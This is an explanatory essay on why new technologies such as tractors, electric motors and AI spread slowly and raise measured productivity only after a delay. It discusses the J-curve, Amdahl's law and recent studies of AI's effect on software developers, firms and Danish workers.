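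Suppose ploughing a field takes ten hours of labour and $4 of other costs with horses, or three hours and $7 with a tractor. At 30 cents an hour, horses cost $7.00 and the tractor $7.90. At 60 cents an hour, horses cost $10.00 and the tractor $8.80. Farmers should switch once the wage passes about 43 cents, even if tractors get no cheaper.

Expected improvements are another reason to wait, because a better model can lower the value of a machine bought today. Using a machine for a year costs its price today minus its value next year, discounted for interest. If a $1,000 tractor will be worth $900 next year and the interest rate is 5 percent, a year's use costs about $143. If a better model is due and the tractor will be worth only $700, a year's use costs about $333.

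Manuelli and Seshadri put these forces into a model without friction. Farmers can rent whatever they need, and each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. With the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely reproduces the tractor's S-shaped spread. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few, especially after 1940.

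This is good evidence that a slow curve does not by itself show that something was holding farmers back, but weaker evidence that nothing was. Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's parameters to match the number of tractors relative to output in 1910 and 1960, so the main test is the path between those years. They also smoothed prices and wages over five years, which they say "in a sense" makes up for leaving out the costs of adjusting, so the smoothing may have brought some friction back in. The model also predicts a faster decline in horses after 1940 than actually occurred.

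The model also takes tractor improvements as given. Gross found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors were useful only for certain jobs and crops. They spread rapidly in those uses and then stalled until manufacturers developed more general machines. In this account, too, many farmers were waiting for a tractor that could do their work.

### Telling delay from waiting

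Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cost. If the cost of automatic switching includes AT&T's new directories, buildings and billing methods, waiting looks sensible for much of the 90 years. In a stricter sense, a firm is delaying only if it keeps people on a task after the machine available at the time would have saved it money, with every cost included.

Judging whether a technology was worth adopting requires using the costs and quality of the time. A 1929 farmer could not buy a 1955 tractor, and treating the two as the same machine makes the farmer look foolish for not buying one. The two accounts of the 1920s cover many of the same farms but reach opposite conclusions, largely because only one adjusts for tractor quality and wages.

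The timing of adoption can also help explain why a technology spread slowly. Nuclear power supplied less than 4 percent of American electricity in 1971, 11 percent by 1980 and about 20 percent by 1990. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the jump to the rise in oil prices, which suggests that utilities had been waiting for nuclear power to become worthwhile. If a technology spreads while its price, its quality and wages stay the same, learning from other users is the more likely explanation.

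The most direct evidence on why adoption was slow comes from comparing similar users. Suppose two farms have the same land, crops and wages, and one buys a tractor five years before the other. If the early buyer made money from the start, the other farm probably waited too long, but if the early buyer lost money, the other was right to wait. AT&T's early trials saved little, which supports its decision to wait at that point, but they don't show whether it could have fixed the problems sooner by trying harder. Economists rarely have such detailed records, so most studies infer the reason for slow adoption from prices and market size.

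### Software delivered over existing networks

Many of these delays had physical causes. AT&T had to rewire its exchanges, and farmers had to replace their horses. The digital technologies that Comin and Hobijn studied are computers, mobile phones and internet connections, so their results do not show how fast a program spreads among people who already have all three. Any prediction for such software, including AI systems used online, has to be based on which of the old causes still apply.

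Software should arrive quickly, because a supplier can offer an online service in most countries on the same day. Its lag is probably shorter than the 15 years for recent technologies. Firm size should matter less than it did for telephones, because a small firm can subscribe without buying equipment, though large American firms still use AI about twice as often as small ones.

Renting also weakens the case for waiting, because a subscriber can change to a better model as soon as it comes out, while a farmer who bought a tractor in 1925 still had a 1925 tractor five years later. But a firm that spends six months building its own software and checks around this year's model loses most of that investment if next year's model makes them unnecessary. A firm that expects this may reasonably delay the set-up while letting its staff use the basic tool.

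The ceiling is harder to predict. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a stress test of how rapid AI adoption might harm the economy, assumes that firms automate feasible tasks along a logistic curve, which levels off at 80 percent of those tasks in the main calibration. Early adoption data cannot confirm this assumption. The ceiling may also rise as the systems improve. If AI adoption follows the same pattern as the tractor's, it will level off in the jobs AI suits now and speed up again when AI becomes more general, so a flat stretch in the data would not mean that diffusion was over.

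Even when a technology can be delivered quickly, connections between tasks can slow its adoption. Feigenbaum and Gross adopt a distinction between "point solutions", which fit into existing work, and "system solutions", which are profitable only if the firm redesigns the work around them. Software that flags suspicious card payments is a point solution, and it spread relatively quickly. Barcode scanners, which shops adopted in the 1970s, were closer to a system solution. They replaced some of the work at the checkout, but to get the full benefit, shops also needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packaging. Factories that replaced steam with electric motors had a similar problem.

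## Reorganisation, the productivity paradox and the J-curve

Electric motors did little for factories that kept working as they had with steam, and the cost of reorganising a factory rarely appears in economic statistics. The spread of computers led economists to debate this problem. In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was writing roughly two decades into the computer era, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) note in *The Productivity J-Curve*, and productivity growth had slowed instead of rising. Economists use the term *productivity paradox* for visible technical progress and investment without a matching rise in measured productivity.

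Erik Brynjolfsson reviewed the early evidence in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993) and set out four possible explanations. Official figures might miss much of what computers produced, such as convenience and variety. The benefits might take years to arrive. Computers might help one firm take customers from another without raising total output. Or managers might be buying computers that were not worth the money. He thought the data were too poor to conclude that computers had failed to raise productivity.

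Growth in American output per hour then rose to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and many economists concluded that computers had raised productivity after a delay. But growth fell back to 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, and the economist Robert Gordon regards the faster decade as a one-off. The computer era therefore gives some support both to people who expect late gains and to people who expect small ones.

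### What electric factories had to rebuild

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, makes the best-known case for patience. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 about 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power used to drive factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. David suggested that someone writing in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos that Solow made about computers.

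In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of the building near the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners built compact factories several storeys high. They placed machines where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

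Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Without shafts overhead, a factory could be a lightly built single-storey building with better lighting and room for cranes. Managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant, and could extend or shut down one part without stopping the rest.

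To get all this, an owner usually needed a new factory. Owners whose brick mills were good for another 20 years had reason to keep them, so the new layout spread first in growing industries that were building anyway. David attributed about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the growth in electric motor capacity, some 40 years after the first power stations. That estimate rests on a statistical association, and much else changed in the 1920s. A single case is also weak evidence of how long another technology will take. A large productivity gain can follow a long flat stretch, as it did with electricity, but with many technologies no gain followed.

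### Four explanations for slow growth

By 2017 the paradox had returned, with AI in place of computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), written for a 2017 conference, compared four explanations, which partly overlap with those from 1993.

Optimists may be wrong about the technology, as they have been before. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much a few existing technologies could add to productivity. The United States had about 3.5 million professional drivers in 2016. If self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million do the same work, 120 million private-sector workers could produce what 122 million did, a productivity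 gain of 1.7 percent. Automating 60 percent of call-centre work would add another 1 percent. They suggested spreading the gains over ten years. Most of that decade has passed, and people still do almost all the driving. Their calculation shows that the gains would be large if firms adopted the technology, but it doesn't show that firms will adopt it.

They also found that slow productivity growth in one decade barely predicts growth in the next. In American data since 1948, labour productivity growth over ten years explains less than 1 percent of the variation in growth over the following ten. A slow decade is therefore a poor reason to expect another, though it doesn't imply that growth will speed up.

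Another possible explanation is that growth has not slowed and the statistics are missing some of it. People spend hours a day on free apps that add little to measured output. But earlier inventions also brought unmeasured benefits, so this explains a slowdown only if the missing part has grown, and several studies using different methods found that it could not account for most of the slowdown. The same check can be made for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers in early 2026, beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, counting the increase would have added about 0.2 percentage points to one year's growth. That is a meaningful amount, but small compared with the fall in growth from 2.8 to 1.3 percent a year.

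The gains may also be real but go to a few firms, which waste resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between leading and average firms has widened in many industries, as have gaps in profit margins. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that unequal gains are not necessarily wasted, and that the waste would have to be enormous to cancel the economy-wide benefits.

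They favour a fourth explanation, in which the optimism and the poor statistics are both correct. A technology with many uses needs a large stock of equipment before it can affect national figures. It also needs complementary inventions and new ways of working, which firms have to discover, develop and install. Investors anticipate the gains while statistics measure past performance, so the gap between them is widest when the technology is most important.

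The explanations imply different evidence:

| Explanation | Firms that have used the technology for years | National statistics |
|---|---|---|
| False hopes | Gain little, even after reorganising | Growth stays low |
| Mismeasurement | Give customers benefits that sales figures omit | Better measurement raises past growth |
| Gains captured by a few | Gain mainly at rivals' expense | Growth stays low while leaders' margins rise |
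| Implementation lags | Lose at first, then gain if they reorganise | Growth rises after firms have reorganised |

More than one explanation of the productivity paradox can be true at once. In the early years, false hopes and implementation lags predict the same national figures, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from inside firms or from later years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer lags because they fit both the progress in the technology and the weak productivity statistics, and because steam and electricity followed the same course. In 2017 they could not yet observe the later gains from AI that this explanation predicts.

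### Investment that nobody counts

If reorganisation takes resources, it should leave a particular error in productivity statistics. Growth accounting divides the growth of output into what comes from more labour, what comes from more capital, and a remainder, which is the growth of TFP:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. TFP growth is then 3 − 0.6 − 1.6 = 0.8 percent. The result depends on counting all output and all inputs.

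Now suppose that some employees stop making goods and spend their time designing new procedures, writing software and training colleagues. Their employer is building intangible capital, but the statistics record only wages paid and fewer goods made. Let Y be the output that statisticians count, U the value of the intangible capital built this year, and R what the existing intangible capital contributes to production. If the workforce, the equipment and true efficiency all stay the same, total output Y + U can change only when R does. Therefore

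change in Y = change in R − change in U

While U is rising, measured output falls because the unmeasured investment is not counted as output. Later, when U falls and R is higher, measured output rises. This rise appears in the statistics as greater efficiency because the intangible capital was not counted as an input.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. It reassigns some of them for three years to reorganise the business. Each unit of their work creates one unit of intangible capital, which does not wear out and yields 0.2 extra units of goods a year, starting the next year.

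| Year | Employees reorganising (U) | Intangible capital at start of year | Goods made (Y) | True output (Y + U) | Goods made if the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 82 | 102 | 80 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 96 | 106 | 90 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 108 | 108 | 100 |

In year 3, 80 people make 80 units of output, and the 10 units of capital built the year before add 2 more. Measured productivity falls by 18 percent in two years, then rises by almost a third in the next two, which looks like a J leaning to the right on a graph.

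True TFP never changes. In year 5 the firm makes 108 units with 100 workers and 8 units' worth of services from its intangible capital, so output relative to all inputs is the same as in year 1. The statistics understate productivity in years 2 to 4 and overstate it by 8 percent in year 5. The firm still gains from the investment. It gave up 10, 18 and 4 units in years 2, 3 and 4, and at 8 extra units a year it recovers those 32 units by the end of year 8, ignoring interest.

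For a whole economy, the 2018 draft expresses the error in growth rates. With one type of technology, the formula is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × i × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here i is measured investment in the technology as a share of output, and m is the unmeasured investment per measured dollar. Suppose firms spend 2 percent of output on software and put three uncounted dollars into training and reorganisation for every dollar of software. If software investment grows by 15 percent a year and the stock of software by 8 percent, measured TFP growth is too low by 3 × 0.02 × 7 = 0.42 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 3 percent while the stock is still growing at 8 percent, measured growth is too high by 0.3 points. The error depends on the gap between the two growth rates, so it disappears once they are equal, even if firms still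 spend heavily on training.

### Estimating the hidden part from share prices

Since nobody records m, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If a firm with an extra dollar of computers is typically worth five dollars more, their method counts the other four dollars as intangible capital that came with the computers. The draft cites an earlier study that found market values up to $11.80 higher for each dollar of computers, with a standard error of about $4.

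The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) applies the method to American data. Adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software makes the level of TFP at the end of 2017 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. This means that hidden returns had not yet offset the hidden investment, so the economy was still in the first part of the J. The draft found little effect for research and development, where firms have invested steadily for decades.

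The draft calculates that hidden AI investment would have needed to be 2.7 to 4.1 times measured AI investment to explain the whole slowdown in growth since the early 2000s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was possible for 2017, given the ratio of hidden to measured investment for computers, but they conceded that AI could explain little of the slowdown in earlier years, when firms were spending far less on it.

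The weak point is inferring intangible capital from share prices. Investors may pay more for a software-heavy firm because it has a monopoly or because they are too optimistic, but the method counts the higher price as evidence of valuable training and procedures in either case. One rival to the lag explanation is that a few dominant firms take the gains, and the estimate does not distinguish between the two. If half of the extra market value came from monopoly profits, m would be half as large, and the 15.9 percent correction would shrink to about 8 percent.

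Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied a similar method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They estimate that official figures understated American TFP growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019, with software accounting for up to 1.4. The error was much smaller in France, Germany and Japan, and in Britain it peaked at about 0.8 points, for organisational capital. They conclude that European and Japanese firms bought software that American firms had spent heavily to develop, and avoided costly reorganisation.

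Bounfour and colleagues' 1.4 points for software is twice the peak that the 2021 paper found, although both studies use share prices, so the size of the correction is uncertain even if the idea is right. They also had no software figures for individual firms and estimated them from industry averages. When a country's result implied negative hidden investment, they treated it as a statistical anomaly and substituted the five-country average. They report that their conclusions did not change when they set hidden investment to zero instead. Their American figures don't trace a full J, because the official figures are too low in almost every year and the later overstatement had not appeared by 2020.

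### Factories that got worse before they got better

Firm records are better evidence than share prices because researchers can observe what happened to production. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses such records to study cotton spinning in France, one of the first industries to mechanise. Before mechanisation, people spun at home. The new machines needed a central source of power, so owners had to bring workers into factories, and nobody knew how best to design or run one.

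The three economists collected plant records from French archives for the years around 1800 and for the 1840s. Early cotton mills varied enormously in productivity, and many were very unproductive. Over the following decades the worst mills disappeared, which accounts for most of the industry's productivity growth. Metallurgy and paper making also got new technology in this period, but they already produced in plants, and their gains were spread more evenly across good and bad producers.

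They interpret this as trial and error. Owners tried different layouts and methods, the bad ones failed, and new mills copied what worked. The comparison with the other two industries is useful because all three had new machines, but only cotton mill owners also had to work out how to organise a factory. Three industries is a small sample, though, and they differed in other ways, including how exposed they were to British competition. Unlike in the example of the invented firm, where the firm that invests later gets the return, much of the gain in French cotton went to new entrants who learned from other people's mistakes, and some of the pioneers got nothing.

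*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, 2025) is the closest modern equivalent. It uses detailed Census Bureau data on American manufacturing plants for 2017 and 2021 to study industrial uses of AI, not chatbots. Plants that used AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also held more half-finished goods in inventory, bought more industrial robots and cut staff.

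These details separate two things that people call a J-curve. In the accounting version, the firm's true productivity never falls, because the missing output has become uncounted capital. In the manufacturing data, production itself seems to have suffered. Half-finished goods pile up when a plant changes its methods while trying to keep up production, because one stage of the process no longer matches the next. McElheran and colleagues accordingly attribute the losses, in the December 2025 version of their paper, to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". The distinction is less sharp in theory, since disruption can be counted as an investment in learning, but a firm short of cash will care a good deal whether its losses are real.

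The losses varied. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, particularly for established firms. This fits the history of the dynamo's adoption, when firms with old buildings had the most to lose.

Later gains are harder to establish because early adopters' faster average growth was found only among those that survived the initial losses. In a hypothetical comparison of 200 similar plants of equal size, 100 adopt AI and 100 do not. Twenty adopters close and the other 80 increase output by 20 percent, while all the non-adopters survive and increase output by 5 percent. The surviving adopters grew four times as much as the non-adopters, but total output fell by 4 percent across all 100 adopters. The real closure rate may be much lower, but a manager deciding whether to adopt needs the result for all adopters, including those that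 closed.

The wording has also become more cautious. The April 2025 abstract claims "causal evidence" of a J-curve, whereas the December version, marked preliminary, reports significant losses followed by medium-term gains. Causation is hard to establish because plants choose whether to adopt, and a struggling plant may be more willing to try something new. The second year of data, 2021, also fell during the pandemic, when supply problems disrupted many factories.

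In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 22.8 percent of establishments in a survey of about 28,500 used any AI in 2021. The share was much lower when weighted by intensity of use. Adopters tended to be larger, to have structured production management, and to already use cloud computing and predictive analytics. Older on-premises computer systems were not associated with adoption in the same way. Plants without the newer systems would have to build them first, which lengthens the unproductive part of the J-curve.

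Among large listed companies, the evidence is thinner. Yu and colleagues scored the annual reports of S&P 500 companies for AI use and found that net profit margins followed a J-curve from companies with no AI to those that had built it into their operations. They found no association between AI use and either capital spending or revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. They call these results descriptive. The curve mainly compares companies at different levels of adoption rather than tracking them after they adopt, so the companies at the top, most of them in technology, may well have had high margins all along.

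### When a J-curve can explain anything

The theory predicts poor results at first and good ones later, but does not specify how much later, so anyone whose technology has disappointed can claim to be at the bottom of the J. In the table above, the firm whose project succeeds makes 90 units and then 82, while the firm whose project fails makes 90 and then 80. An outsider with two years of sales figures could not tell which was which. By year 4 the difference is six units, but the failing firm's managers might still say that the reorganisation needs another year.

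The remedy is to commit to predictions before the results arrive. A firm that claims to be investing in reorganisation should be able to show spending on it, such as staff hours, training budgets or consultants' fees. Without it, low productivity is not evidence of reorganisation. The theory also predicts a recovery at firms that redesigned their work. If after five years they do no better than firms that merely bought licences, implementation lags are a poor explanation for that technology's low productivity. McElheran and colleagues come closest to this kind of test, because researchers can observe inventories and robot purchases while the losses are happening.

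The J-curve implies that official productivity figures are too low while firms build intangible capital and too high when they draw on it, so part of any later boom would also be mismeasurement. In the invented firm, measured productivity grows by 12.5 percent in the final year although true TFP is flat. Correcting the bad years upwards but accepting the good years at face value counts the same returns twice.

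### American productivity since 2019

The question has become practical because American productivity growth has picked up. Bounfour and colleagues cite a March 2026 Bureau of Labor Statistics release that puts growth at 2.1 percent a year in the business cycle that began in the last quarter of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous cycle. Over the six years to the end of 2025, the extra 0.6 points a year add up to about 3.6 percent more output per hour.

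Bounfour and colleagues attribute the acceleration to digitalisation in service industries and consider it consistent with their estimate that official figures understated growth before 2020. On this reading, the software investment of the 2010s is now producing returns.

It could be right, but simpler explanations also fit the figures. The Bureau measures output per hour, which, unlike TFP, also rises when workers get more equipment. The pandemic closed many low-productivity businesses and moved people between jobs. The previous cycle is also a low starting point, because it included the financial crisis and a slow recovery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put average labour productivity growth since the war at about 2 percent a year, so the recent rate is close to normal. If a slow decade is almost no help in predicting the next one, a return to the average needs no special cause.

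AI cannot explain much of the early acceleration, because fewer than 5 percent of American firms were using it to produce goods or services at the start of 2024, four years into the cycle. AI may have contributed later, but the gain of about 0.7 percent that Acemoglu expects over a full decade is only a fifth of the extra growth so far. AI alone could account for the acceleration only if it raised productivity several times more than he expects.

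The J-curve makes AI an odd explanation for higher productivity growth now. Global corporate investment in AI rose by 130 percent in 2025, to $582 billion, according to Stanford HAI. If firms are also putting unmeasured effort into reorganising around AI, and that effort is accelerating, then under the formula measured productivity growth should understate true growth. If the official figure is strong during an investment boom, true growth may be higher still, older investments may be paying off at the same time, or firms may be buying AI without reorganising much.

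If AI were behind the upturn, growth should have risen most in the industries that use it most. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) compared each American sector's contribution to productivity growth with the share of its firms that had adopted AI by 2025, weighting firms by employment, and found mixed results. Sector comparisons are crude because a large sector contributes more to the total than a small one with the same growth rate, and because early adopters differ from other industries in many ways. Stanford HAI similarly describes the gains within narrow tasks as measurable and the evidence for the whole economy as "early and mixed".

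## Why faster tasks can leave output almost unchanged

Hidden investment is one explanation for why studies find large gains on narrow tasks but only weak evidence of gains across the whole economy. A simpler explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work, and the rest takes as long as before. Software is the best industry for studying this effect because developers use AI heavily and their tools record each stage of the work.

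### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967, about machines with several processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the parts that must run in sequence set a limit. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which one part gets faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it has become.

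Suppose a programmer spends 100 hours on a new feature, 80 of them writing code and 20 deciding what to build and checking the result. If a tool doubles the speed of writing, the feature takes 60 hours, and the programmer can produce 1.7 times as much. If writing becomes ten times faster, the feature takes 28 hours, and the programmer can produce 3.6 times as much. Even if writing takes no time at all, the other 20 hours remain, so the programmer can produce at most five times as much. If writing code takes only 30 of the 100 hours, eliminating that time raises output by just 43 percent.

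Checking can also reduce the maximum gain in output. On a 100-hour project, a programmer who did not write the code may need 40 hours instead of 20 for everything else. Even if writing the code took no time, that would multiply output by 2.5 instead of 5.

The law also assumes that the time saved goes into the remaining work. A programmer working alone can easily arrange that, but a team may not be able to. Suppose 80 people write code, 20 people review it, and writing becomes instant. If the 80 cannot review, the 20 reviewers still approve the same number of features each week, so output does not rise. If all 80 learn to review, output rises fivefold.

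### When one task can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every step is needed in fixed proportions, but people can often change the mix. If code is nearly free, a firm can build three versions of a feature and see which one customers use, instead of spending weeks on interviews beforehand. Replacing some expensive work with cheap work in this way raises the limit on the overall gain.

Economists measure this choice with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when the proportions are fixed, and higher when one kind of work can more easily replace another. If people can move freely to the slower tasks, the formula becomes

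Overall gain = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

The formula reduces to Amdahl's law when σ is zero and approaches s^p as σ approaches 1. The table applies it to a tool that speeds up 80 percent of the work.

| Speed of the faster part | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 25 | No limit | No limit |

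When the tool is only twice as fast, σ has little effect on the gain, so early results can't show which column applies. The columns differ more once the tool is much faster. If σ is below 1, which is when economists call the tasks complements, the gain has a limit no matter how good the tool is, but there is no limit if σ is 1 or higher.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks the tasks in an economy are complements, and he calls the scarcest ones weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

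Jones calculates that fully automating a group of tasks can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), where p is the tasks' share of spending. This formula resembles Amdahl's ceiling but rests on different assumptions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows that it corresponds to a σ of 0.5 with the amount of all other work held fixed. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so by this formula an unlimited supply of it would raise American output by only about 2 percent.

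Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied weak links in US economic history. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with the same improvement in machines. Better machines on a fixed set of tasks would soon have run into weak links, and most growth came from automating more tasks.

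The 87 percent figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had no records of which tasks firms automated each year, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also mark the draft as preliminary.

### A trial that became hard to repeat

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one.

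The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them about 20 percent of their time. The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The developers' mistaken beliefs still matter because many estimates of AI's benefits rely on people's own reports of time saved.

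METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. It paid ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones $50 an hour, down from $150, according to the blog post *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026). The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both margins of error included zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that people were already quoting the 18 percent as a finding.

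METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If the developer keeps three of the five helpful tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 14 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it cannot determine how much more.

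In a May 2026 survey, METR asked people separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced, but warned that respondents struggle with complicated questions about quantities. Speed and value need separate measures because even a perfect trial of task times would not show whether more software reached users.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages. Programmers save related changes together as a commit and submit finished work as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it joins the main code. A release is a version packaged for users.

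The researchers compared developers before and after they adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a control developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because current developers who seemed not to use AI might be using it privately. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside the developer |
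|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Autonomous agents added another 34 percent to commits. Demirer and colleagues add up the three effects for headline figures of 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases. The sums combine different groups, since the autocomplete users adopted in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The release figure also excludes any effect from autonomous agents, because they cannot publish a release.

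Busy developers may be more likely to try new tools, which would exaggerate the gains. To check, the researchers ran the same comparison for Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found 23 percent more commits. Even if all of that were bias, it would explain only a small part of the 109 percent. The release figures are less reliable, since Claude Code's users published 29 percent more releases but users of GitHub's own agent and of OpenAI's Codex showed almost no increase.

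Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to the autocomplete column and got a σ of 0.25, which makes code and the human work that follows it strong complements. By their estimates, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people did no more work at the later stages. The model has only two parameters, fitted to five numbers, but it reproduces the steep fall in the first few rows.

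Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. Before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month, and in April 2026 about 100,000 did. Yet each month's new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier ones had. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no more time to discover them.

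The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, and many teams deliver updates without packaging a release on GitHub, so the gain in finished software could be larger than 30 percent. Gaps in the data are less likely to explain why app use did not increase.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its productivity with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told each engineer to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limits on use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

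Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this rise might have happened without AI. When the researchers compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which used only developers who had not yet adopted AI as controls, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, though the 18 percent estimate is also consistent with no gain. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

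A target encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The gain was 44 percent in newer projects and a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Reviewing became the bottleneck because the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by shifting reviews to AI tools. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent.

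The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure misses many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also say they did not measure what the additional code accomplished. Pull requests come in the middle of Demirer and colleagues' chain, so their number could double while what customers receive increases much less.

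### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has better data on whether such gains reach pay and working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys from late 2023 and 2024 to official records for 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces. The surveys covered 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff.

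Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. The result also holds for heavy users and for workers who reported large gains.

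If people had used the saved time to work less, hours would have fallen by about 3 percent, and the records rule out a drop that large. The study could have missed a rise in pay, because earnings would have risen by less than 1 percent if a quarter of the saving had reached wages, which is too little for it to detect. Neither hours nor earnings measure output, so workers could have produced 3 percent more without being paid for it.

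Some of the time saved probably went into new work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers had added tasks such as producing content with AI, overseeing the AI and fitting it into existing systems. Some users moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average pay. These results cover chatbots up to late 2024, not the agents that developers adopted afterwards.

### Whether the slow step stays slow

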